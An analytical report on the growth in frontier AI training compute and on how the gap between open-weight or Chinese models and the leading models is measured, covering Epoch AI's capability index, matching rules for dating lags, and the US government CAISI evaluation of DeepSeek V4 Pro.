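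The rest of the shortfall probably comes from developers not disclosing their models' training compute. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a chart drawn from Epoch AI's database, doesn't plot models without a compute figure, so the recorded count can level off while the real one keeps rising.

A rough cost calculation suggests that this is happening. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes a chip with a top speed of about 10^15 operations a second, running at 15% to 35% of that speed during the main training run and costing $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. On those assumptions, a 10^26 FLOP run costs between about $120 million and $560 million. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill for July to September 2026 was almost $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, enough for more than 15 such runs even at the higher cost. Anthropic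 therefore very likely has at least one model above the threshold. Epoch AI's 2025 list put Claude Opus 4 above it, based on a speculative estimate that its newer table omits.

The number of undisclosed models is harder to estimate. If the five developers whose chip use Epoch AI tracks had each completed two separate runs above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026, the total would be ten, as in the conservative scenario. To reach 30, each would need to complete six in less than two years, not counting upgrades to existing models, unless many other developers had also passed the threshold. The true total may well be between 10 and 30, which would make Epoch AI's median too high, but not extremely so.

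The same uncertainty applies to the next threshold, 10^27 FLOP. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the first models above it appear about a year after the first above 10^26, which would be around early 2026. Epoch AI has not estimated any model's training compute to be that high. Forecasters at the RAND Forecasting Initiative have been predicting whether any developer will train such a model before June 2027. When their question opened, the largest known model was Grok 4, at half the required compute.

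Kumar and Manning's totals are for the end of 2028. The count above 10^25 FLOP was about 30 when they wrote and at least 36 by June 2026. From then on, it would have to grow by about 50 models a year to reach 165, or about 27 a year to reach 103, the bottom of their range. Disclosed models are arriving far more slowly. But a 10^25 FLOP run costs only about $12 million to $56 million by the same calculation, so there are probably many undisclosed models above that threshold too.

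Kumar and Manning's forecast for the moving threshold has been more accurate, as far as anyone can check. On Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, five models from the first half of 2025 had more than a tenth of Grok-3's compute: Grok-3 itself, GPT-4.5, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and the unfinished Llama 4 Behemoth. The list gives no compute figure for another five models from those months. So between five and ten models may have qualified in half a year, and the forecast implies seven or eight. The five models with figures came from four developers, and the other five all came from OpenAI and Google.

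Two of Kumar and Manning's assumptions now look high. Epoch AI found in its spending analysis that final training runs take up less than half of developers' research and development compute. If research and development used half of all AI compute, final runs would get under a quarter of the total, well below 40%. Total compute may also grow more slowly than they assumed. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Four years at that rate would multiply total compute by 39, compared with 283 at 4.1 times a year. If the pattern of model sizes stayed the same, models at the end of that period would be about a seventh as large as Kumar and Manning expected, and fewer would pass 10^26 FLOP.

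The leading developers are growing faster than that. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. A dollar also tends to buy more computing each year, so both companies probably have a growing share of the world's AI compute, even as the number of models above any fixed threshold rises.

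## Epoch's capability index and the lag in months

Developers who keep a model's training compute secret usually still publish its test results, so capability is easier to track than compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 41 benchmarks into one score for each model, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index. On this scale, Epoch AI put open-weight models about three months behind the frontier in October 2025 and four months behind in May 2026, while Chinese models had been seven months behind on average since 2023. These figures differ less than they appear to, because each uses a different rule for deciding when one model has matched another.

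### From test results to one scale

The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. If two students get 60% but one sat a much harder exam, their marks alone are misleading. The results of other students who sat both exams can show how much harder it was.

Applied to AI, the method gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* links them with this formula:

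expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The result is an S-shaped, or logistic, curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. More capable models should score higher, approaching 100%, and less capable ones should score lower.

The slope determines how quickly scores rise around the 50% point. Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (abstract visual puzzles), have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

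| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points of capability needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI is better than WeirdML at separating models with a capability of around 145, but WeirdML is useful over a wider range. Models far above 145 all score near 100% on ARC-AGI and models far below it all score near 0%, so the scores are little help in ranking the models within either group.

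The method can compare two models that have no test in common. Suppose, for example, that every benchmark has a slope of 0.1, so a model 10 points above a benchmark's difficulty should score 73%. Model A took only test X and scored 50%, so its capability equals X's difficulty. Model B took only test Y and scored 73%, so it is 10 points above Y's difficulty. A third model took both tests and scored 73% on X and 50% on Y, so Y is 10 points harder than X. Model B is therefore 20 points more capable than model A and should score about 88% on X.

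In practice, nobody knows the slopes in advance and scores are noisy. Epoch AI therefore estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together, using only test scores, without release dates or compute. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, where a test is most informative.

Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025, according to its *FAQ*. The units are arbitrary, but a 10-point difference should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the length of tasks a model could complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. If that still held, a model eight points ahead could complete tasks about three times as long.

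*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind the index. Google DeepMind, one of the developers ranked in the index, funded the paper, and some of its researchers worked on it. Epoch AI has full rights over the index.

### Looking backward and forward

The backward-looking lag is how long ago the frontier reached the follower's level, and the forward-looking lag is how long the follower will take to reach the frontier's. The two can be very different, as they were on the day OpenAI released o3, according to Epoch AI's data from September 2026.

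On 16 April 2025, o3 scored 147.1 on Epoch's index, and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 139.7. OpenAI's o1 had passed DeepSeek-R1's level on 17 December 2024, so the backward-looking lag was 120 days, or about four months. The first open-weight model to beat o3 was Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, on 27 January 2026, so the forward-looking lag was 286 days, or over nine months. Someone who used the four-month lag in April 2025 to predict when an open-weight model would catch up with o3 would have said August, about five months too early.

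Even these figures depend on what counts as a match. An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, came within one point of o3 on 6 November 2025. Counting that as a match would cut the forward-looking lag to 204 days.

### Three ways to date a match

The frontier rises in jumps, so a follower's score usually falls between those of two leading models. The lag is commonly measured from the date of the next frontier model above the follower's score, the date of the next one below it, or the date when a trend line fitted to the frontier passed that score.

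Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's May 2026 table. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.5, had passed that level five months earlier. By September, new test results had moved Kimi K2.6 to 151.0 and Gemini 3 Pro to 153.1. The three methods give these results with the September data:

| Method | What Kimi K2.6 is matched to | Date | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
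| Next model above | Gemini 3 Pro (153.1) | 18 November 2025 | 153 days (5.0 months) |
| Next model below | GPT-5 Pro (150.3) | 7 October 2025 | 195 days (6.4 months) |
| Fitted trend | Trend line at 151.0 | about 31 August 2025 | 232 days (7.6 months) |

The first method favors the follower, because it treats Kimi K2.6 as equal to a model that scores two points higher. The second lengthens the lag by counting from the release of a model that Kimi K2.6 has already beaten. A trend line smooths out the jumps between models, but it can reach a score before any real model does. It did so here, since GPT-5 Pro was about two points below the line when it came out.

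### Why the error interval makes the lag look too uncertain

In the May table, Kimi K2.6 has a 90% error interval from 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom of that interval, the next model above it is GPT-5, from August 2025, so the lag is more than eight months. At the top, Kimi K2.6 scores higher than every model available on its release date, including GPT-5.4 Pro at 157.7, so there is no lag.

This range is much too wide, because most of the error affects all recent models in the same way. GPT-5 has an interval of 146.4 to 157.6 in the same table, even though its score is 150 by definition, and Gemini 3 Pro's interval goes up to 161.4. The top of each model's interval is between seven and eight points above its central score. If slightly different test data stretched the upper part of the scale, all three scores would rise together, and Kimi K2.6 would probably still be just below Gemini 3 Pro.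 Comparing the top of Kimi's interval with Gemini's central score applies this shared error to Kimi alone.

Epoch AI avoids this mistake by comparing models in pairs. It randomly resamples its benchmark results many times, refits the index to each sample, and checks which of the two models scores higher. An error that shifts both scores equally therefore doesn't affect the comparison.

The September table gives no interval for GPT-5 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two models that fix the scale. The other intervals show each model's position relative to those two, and Kimi K2.6's interval is only 149.4 to 152.6. The next-model-above method then gives a lag of between five and just over eight months. The lag is still uncertain, but the data no longer suggest that it might be zero.

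### Epoch AI's results

| Followers | Period or publication date | Average lag | Average score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months, reported as about 3 | 7 points |
| Chinese models | 2023 to about December 2025 | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 | |
| Open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 months | 8 points |
| Open-weight models, furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months | |
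| Open-weight models, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | |

Epoch AI calculated the October 2025 figure by averaging how long open-weight models took to reach each of a range of capability levels. It counted two models as matched if the difference between their scores was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2, for example, counted as catching up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. At times the gap closed completely. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

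The May 2026 study instead averaged the lag over days. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI found the best open-weight model and the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This standard was lenient, because the open-weight model had to win in only 5% of the paired comparisons. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher central score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

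The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models were falling behind, because the method changed and the first estimate's 90% interval, 1.1 to 5.3 months, includes four. The first study also lacked scores for some of the newest open-weight models, such as gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2, so it probably overstated the gap at the end of its period.

Epoch AI measured the seven-month lag for Chinese models differently from the four-month lag for open-weight models, so the two figures are compatible even though nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. For the Chinese models, it used a stricter rule that counted scores as equal only if they were within one point of each other. It also covered a longer period, including the 14 months before any Chinese model caught up with GPT-4 in May 2024. Under the stricter rule, the 2026 lag for open-weight models is six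 months, close to the Chinese average. American developers made every model at the frontier throughout the period.

All these lags could be underestimates. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, possibly because their developers work harder to raise their public scores. Closed developers also do not always release their best models, so the best released model can be behind the best one that exists.

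The more recent results come from narrower tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity in October 2026, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Epoch AI's general index includes almost no cybersecurity tests, so it made this comparison with a separate cyber index that adds 34 of them. In September, it had found a lag of about seven months on a spatial reasoning test that uses 60 photographs of people's IKEA furniture builds. The best score on that test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Both lags are closer to the strict estimate of six months than to the lenient estimate of four.

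### Why eight points is more than four months

Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, an eight-point gap should take about seven months to cross (8 ÷ 14 × 12), but the dated lag for the same period is four months.

The lenient matching rule explains most of the difference. It counts an open-weight model as equal to more recent leading models that are probably a few points better. The strict rule increases the dated lag to six months.

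Jumps at the frontier can account for the rest. When Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026, it was 6.1 points behind the leader, GPT-5.4 Pro, in the May table. That is 5.3 months of progress at 14 points a year, close to the dated lag of five months. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 7.8 points, or 6.6 months of progress. The dated lag grew by only three days, because it looks back to when the leader passed the follower's level, and a new model at the top does not change that date.

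The rate of progress can also change. Before reasoning models, the frontier rose by about six points a year, so an eight-point gap would have meant a lag of 16 months. Extending Epoch AI's trend to mid-November 2026 gives a leading score of about 168, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a page comparing that model with others, lists a best score of 173. That is within the range but well above 168, though new data had also raised some older models' scores.

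These revisions matter when two models are close. Claude Opus 4.5 was three points behind Gemini 3 Pro in the September data but only about one point behind by November. The score of Moonshot's original Kimi K2, which had already been released, changed much more, from 134.8 in the October 2025 table to 140.6 in the May 2026 table. That increase equals five months of progress at the current rate.

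### How the lag grows between releases

Even if every score stayed fixed, a follower would fall another day behind each day until its next release. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives an example, using the next-model-above method with a different scale, the Progress Index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, but its lag had grown to 93 days, only because 29 days had passed since its release. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led by then with 368, but the lag would have been 93 days even if Anthropic had never released it.

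"Two months behind" and "three months behind" are therefore both correct descriptions of Kimi K3.1 Pro, on different days. A model's lag is lowest on its release day. If a developer released a model every 120 days and was always 64 days behind on release day, its lag would grow to 184 days just before each new release and average 124 days, almost twice the release-day figure. Epoch AI's daily averages for 2026 include this growth, but a list of release-day lags does not.

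A new release doesn't always shorten the lag. In Epoch AI's September data, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 beat Kimi K2.6 by one point when it came out on 16 June 2026. But Gemini 3 Pro was still the next model above it, so the open-weight lag kept growing and reached 210 days. A model scoring just over a point higher than GLM-5.2 would have passed Gemini 3 Pro and cut the lag by more than three weeks.

GLM-5.2 also shows how much the lag depends on the choice of index. The web page *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) applied the same next-model-above method to another Artificial Analysis scale, the Intelligence Index. On that scale, GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released only 3.4 months earlier. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.4 scores more than four points higher than GLM-5.2, and the lag is 6.9 months.

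Epoch AI's index sometimes gives the shorter lag. Raschka found that DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at release, but in Epoch AI's September data the lag was only 34 days, because R1 scored above o1-preview and only o1 scored higher. A lag in months is meaningful only when stated with the index, the matching rule and the date.

Raschka's comparison also separates open-weight models by country. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December, two days after its release. Its lag was nearly twice that of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a Chinese developer led its American competitors in open-weight models by about three months, even though American companies led overall.

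### Gaps among the leading closed developers

Comparing developers with one another helps show how many companies are at the frontier, which comparing all open-weight models with the frontier does not. The following table compares five large American developers on 1 September 2026, using Epoch AI's data and the next-model-above method.

| Developer | Best model | ECI | Points behind | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
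| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | 84 days |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 | 180 days |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 | 208 days |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 208 days |

OpenAI's lag of nearly three months is misleading. Its best model scored less than one point below Anthropic's, and each score had an error interval about six points wide, so the two companies were practically level. Under the strict matching rule, even the smallest difference counts as a lag. xAI's lag is similarly sensitive to small differences. It would have been four weeks shorter if Grok 4.6, which scored less than a tenth of a point below GPT-5.3 Codex, had matched it.

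The gap between the top two and the other three was larger, at about five to seven points. Google's best entry was a Flash model, one of its smaller models, so the table may understate what Google could build. But Google, xAI and Meta were no closer to the leaders than the best Chinese developers. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scored 156.4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3, although other tests give different estimates of how good Kimi K3 is. The clearest division in these data was between the top two companies and everyone else, rather than between closed and open models or between the United States and China.

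Changes in first place seem to show that competition has become much fiercer. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023, according to Epoch AI, and no model has led for as long since. The second-longest lead, o1's, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times after February 2024 and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. The article draws the same conclusion about competition.

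But a model can lose first place to another model from the same company. In the September data, 13 models took the lead between September 2024 and June 2026. Ten came from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Anthropic. OpenAI replaced its own model in seven of the 12 changes of leader, and the lead passed from one developer to another in the other five. OpenAI had the highest-scoring model on 596 of the 635 days between the release of o1-mini on 12 September 2024 and that of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Google had it on the other 39.

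OpenAI's lead was often small, however. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which left Anthropic only 1.2 points behind, or about a month of progress at the current rate.

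## The US government's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

An estimate of a model's lag depends as much on the tests used as on the rule for matching models. DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model, on 24 April 2026. The US government tested it through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. On 1 May, CAISI (2026) reported that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested. It put the model about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. By CAISI's reading, DeepSeek's own published scores implied a lag of only about two months.

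### How CAISI ran the test

CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were held-out benchmarks, whose questions are not public, so developers are unlikely to have trained models on them. One was PortBench, which CAISI built. The model has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language, and CAISI checks the result with hidden test cases. The other was the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, a collection of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. "Semi-private" means a few outside parties may have seen the questions.

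CAISI put the models on one scale using a simplified version of the method behind Epoch AI's index. The simplified version lets tasks differ in difficulty but not in slope. CAISI fitted it to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including seven on which V4 Pro was not tested. It weighted fields equally, and benchmarks equally within each field. It then drew trend lines through the leading American and Chinese models.

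CAISI ran V4 Pro with DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's score on the science test GPQA-Diamond. For tasks that take many steps, every model used the same simple agent software, which lets a model issue commands and read the results. Every model also had the same budget of one million "weighted" tokens on PortBench and the cybersecurity test, and half a million on SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of real bugs in public software projects. Each token a model writes counts as one weighted token, and each token it reads counts as a fraction of one.

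### DeepSeek's scores and CAISI's

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compares V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other Chinese models on 22 benchmarks. V4 Pro had the best score on three coding and mathematics tests. It did much worse on some others. On Apex, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it scored 38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61%. CAISI's summary of these results was that V4 Pro was roughly equal to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

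DeepSeek's own report estimates a shorter lag, saying that V4 Pro's results on reasoning tests suggest "approximately 3 to 6 months". Its estimate therefore differs from the government's by two to five months, not the six months that CAISI's comparison implies.

Only two benchmarks appear in both DeepSeek's and CAISI's results. On GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek reported 90.1% for V4 Pro and CAISI measured 90%. On SWE-Bench Verified, DeepSeek reported 80.6% and CAISI measured 74%. CAISI says that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, agent software and token budgets. But Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% in DeepSeek's table and 79% in CAISI's, a smaller drop than V4 Pro's, so its lead over V4 Pro was 0.2 points in DeepSeek's results and five points in CAISI's.

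Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) made a stronger claim for GLM-5.2 in June 2026, placing its coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8 and 60% for the older Opus 4.6.

### Three tests that produce most of the gap

These are CAISI's scores for V4 Pro and three American models. GPT-5.4 mini is a smaller, cheaper OpenAI model. Technical problems affected its ARC-AGI-2 run.

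| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (held-out) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | 79% | 63% | | 46% |
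| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Overall rating | | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

In mathematics, V4 Pro was within three points of GPT-5.5 and ahead of Opus 4.6 on all three tests. It also beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience. CAISI's results in these fields fit DeepSeek's description of V4 Pro as about level with Opus 4.6, though a test on which every model scores over 90% cannot distinguish well between them.

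Brand and Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, published in the newsletter Interconnects, that most of the gap comes from CTF-Archive-Diamond, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench. In a rough calculation, averaging the percentage-point differences between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro within each field and then across the five fields gives a gap of 20 points, and these three benchmarks account for 89% of it. If all nine benchmarks counted equally, the gap would be 14 points. CAISI's weighting makes the gap larger because cybersecurity and abstract reasoning have one benchmark each, while mathematics has three.

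No choice of weights is neutral. Someone worried about hackers might want cybersecurity to count for more than a fifth, and someone choosing a model for teaching might leave it out. But V4 Pro's cybersecurity score is the least certain of its nine scores, because CAISI ran only some of the 285 challenges and estimated the overall result from them.

### From ratings to odds

On CAISI's scale, every 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 and a 90% chance is odds of 9. GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, which makes its odds 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high. Opus 4.6 was 199 points ahead, so its odds were about three times as high. What this means for the chance of success depends on the task:

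| V4 Pro's chance | Opus 4.6's chance | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 61% |
| 50% | 76% | 93% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

A factor of 14 is consistent with PortBench, where scores of 44% and 78% differ by a factor of only 4.5 in odds, because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose V4 Pro had a 10% chance on half of a benchmark's tasks and a 90% chance on the rest. It would score 50% overall, and GPT-5.5, with 14 times the odds on each task, would score 80%. These are close to the actual scores on both PortBench and ARC-AGI-2.

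CAISI gives V4 Pro's rating a 95% margin of error of plus or minus 28 points. If V4 Pro was level with GPT-5, the American frontier rose by about 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or 54 points a month. At that rate, 28 points is only about two weeks of progress. The margin does not include the effect of choosing different benchmarks, which could easily change the estimated lag by months.

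The ratings also show a large gap between American developers. Opus 4.6 was rated closer to V4 Pro than to GPT-5.5, but it was already two and a half months old when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, in the same week as V4 Pro. CAISI's headline figure compares countries, so it gives little information about how many companies are near the top. The score tables for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 include no models from Google, xAI or Meta.

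### Why public tests show a smaller gap

An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models?*, found the same kind of difference across 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. For each benchmark, the analysts set score thresholds, usually five points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to pass each one. From about 110 measurements, they estimated that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

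CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap is at the bottom of the LessWrong analysis's range for private tests, even though seven of CAISI's nine benchmarks were public. The two results are not fully independent, since both use ARC-AGI-2. Some of the "private" tests in the LessWrong analysis were also only partly private. For example, OpenAI had access to FrontierMath questions, which could have raised closed models' scores and made the gap look larger than it was.

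One explanation for the difference is contamination, in which test questions or answers get into a model's training data. Another is tuning, in which a developer trains a model on tasks that resemble well-known benchmarks, or chooses training methods that raise its scores on them, without using the actual questions. Both raise public scores more than general ability, so they would make followers look closer to the frontier if they affected followers' models more than the leader's.

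CAISI's results don't show that DeepSeek did either. The largest gap, 39 points, was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI's later assessment lists as public. Like that test, the three mathematics tests and FrontierScience were public and missing from DeepSeek's report, yet V4 Pro did well on them. If DeepSeek had simply tuned its model to the tests in its report, V4 Pro should have done worse on those four.

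GPT-5.4 mini is a closed American model, but its scores follow almost the same pattern as V4 Pro's: 73% on SWE-Bench Verified, 41% on PortBench and 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond. The gap between public and held-out scores is therefore probably due in part to the tests' difficulty. Well-known public tests have been around long enough for many models to do well on them, while the best models still score well above the rest on newer, harder tests. OpenAI may also have tuned its small model to public tests, so this comparison does not rule out tuning, but it makes it less likely that a specifically Chinese or open-weight habit is the whole explanation.

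Difficulty and tuning have different implications for concentration. If the public tests are too easy, the followers can do the easier work and the leaders' advantage is limited to hard tasks. If developers have tuned their models to the tests, the followers may be worse than their scores suggest, even at ordinary work that doesn't resemble a benchmark.

### Whether the set-up held V4 Pro back

Brand and Lambert also objected to CAISI's simple agent software. Developers train their models to work in richer coding tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and a bare command line with a fixed budget can make a model look less able than it is. For example, they noted that benchmarks of this kind imply that AI cannot yet move applications from one programming language to another, although the software project Bun had been converted in this way, with a million lines changed.

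This is good evidence that PortBench scores understate what models can do, but weaker evidence about the gap, because the same set-up may hold back GPT-5.5 just as much. SWE-Bench Verified results suggest that the set-up lowered V4 Pro's score more than Opus 4.6's. But DeepSeek's own test also used simple tools, a command line and a file editor, so the cause may have been the token budget or the prompt. DeepSeek allowed up to 500 steps and a context of 512,000 tokens.

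Correcting that one score would barely change the average gap of 20 points, which would have fallen by less than one point even if V4 Pro had matched GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified. A better set-up could matter more on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, where nobody has published a comparison. It would probably matter less on ARC-AGI-2, which consists of puzzles rather than coding work.

Prompts can also noticeably affect scores. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt that Zhipu supplied, and found that scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. An evaluator who didn't use that prompt would have made the model look worse for reasons unrelated to its ability.

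Brand thinks the best open models are closer to closed ones in real use than the benchmarks suggest, while Lambert thinks closed models are further ahead. In an earlier article, *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) argued that treating the gap between open and closed models as a single distance hides which capabilities the models have. CAISI's table supports that view, since V4 Pro matched GPT-5.5 on one test but got less than half its score on another.

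### Private tests and an interested tester

Keeping questions secret protects a benchmark from contamination but prevents outsiders from checking the results. Nobody outside CAISI can rerun PortBench to find out whether a bug or an odd scoring rule lowered V4 Pro's score. ARC-AGI-2 is less of a problem because an independent foundation runs it, though CAISI averages the scores differently from the official leaderboard.

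NIST suggests that evaluators in this position release a representative sample of tasks and keep the rest private, or at least describe their settings and how they checked transcripts for cheating. CAISI gives the token budgets and agent software for its evaluation of V4 Pro, and says that fuller accounts of PortBench and the rating method will follow.

CAISI also has a stake in the result. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and its work is part of NIST's effort to advance "American leadership in AI". CAISI's announcement of its first DeepSeek evaluation, in September 2025, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind."

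CAISI answers the charge that it picked convenient tests by saying it committed to its whole set of benchmarks in advance. If so, it could not have dropped tests on which V4 Pro did well, and the published table includes several of those. But committing in advance doesn't make the original choice of fields neutral, and it doesn't apply to how CAISI presented the results. The chart comparing CAISI's findings with DeepSeek's shows only benchmarks on which V4 Pro trailed.

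It is unclear which way a political bias would push the result, because a large gap suggests that American policy is working, while a small one helps those who want tougher measures against China. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party cited NIST's finding that a Zhipu model was the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released. They argued that the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer held in areas such as cybersecurity. CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese developers. It found that V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks it compared, whereas CAISI's 2025 evaluation had found DeepSeek's models more expensive than a comparable American one.

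Other methods come fairly close to the eight-month figure, which is the strongest reason to take it seriously. Epoch AI's data gave six months under the stricter matching rule, and 7.6 months with a fitted trend line for Kimi K2.6, which was released four days before V4 Pro. CAISI also uses trend lines, so part of the difference between its estimate and Epoch AI's better-known figure of four months may come from the matching rule rather than the tests.

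### From DeepSeek V3.1 to GLM-5.2

CAISI has published four general evaluations of Chinese models. The first, in 2025, covered three DeepSeek models and found that the best American model solved over 20% more software and cybersecurity tasks than V3.1, the best of the three. In December 2025, CAISI called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on V3.1. Neither announcement gave the Chinese models' lag in months. The evaluations of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 followed in 2026.

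Four benchmarks appear in the results for all four models: SWE-Bench Verified, GPQA and two mathematics tests, OTIS-AIME-2025 and SMT 2025. The table covers the software test and the first of the mathematics tests. The gaps are between the Chinese model and the best generally available American model that CAISI listed beside it:

| Chinese model | CAISI's results | Gap on SWE-Bench Verified | Gap on OTIS-AIME-2025 | Overall lag |
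|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | September 2025 | 11.9 points | 14.3 points | not given |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | 10.5 points | 7.6 points | not given |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | 7.4 points | 2.9 points | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 11.8 points | 1.4 points | about 6 months |

The mathematics gap has almost disappeared, largely because both sides now score close to 100%. The software gap shrank and then returned to its original size. The figures for Kimi K2 Thinking probably make it look closer to the frontier than it was, because CAISI compared it with the same American models it had used for V3.1, not newer ones.

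Brand and Lambert read CAISI's May chart as showing that the gap was widening. CAISI did not say this in its text, where it described a lead of roughly eight months as typical. Few models set a new national record, so each trend line depends on a few points, and adding one or two can change its slope. Brand and Lambert also noted that on Epoch AI's index the gap had stayed between three and seven months since DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025. The LessWrong analysis, however, found that the gap had grown since then.

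CAISI next judged GLM-5.2 to be level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which makes the lag about six months, down from eight for V4 Pro. But this is not a clean comparison either, because CAISI's table for GLM-5.2 adds a second cybersecurity benchmark and has no abstract reasoning test, whereas V4 Pro's included ARC-AGI-2, one of its worst results. On the seven tests outside cybersecurity that both GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro took, their scores were within about two points of each other, and V4 Pro was slightly ahead on PortBench. CAISI's July results for American models also partly describe systems that the public could not use, because they include Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not generally available, and CAISI ran the American models with some of their safeguards switched off.

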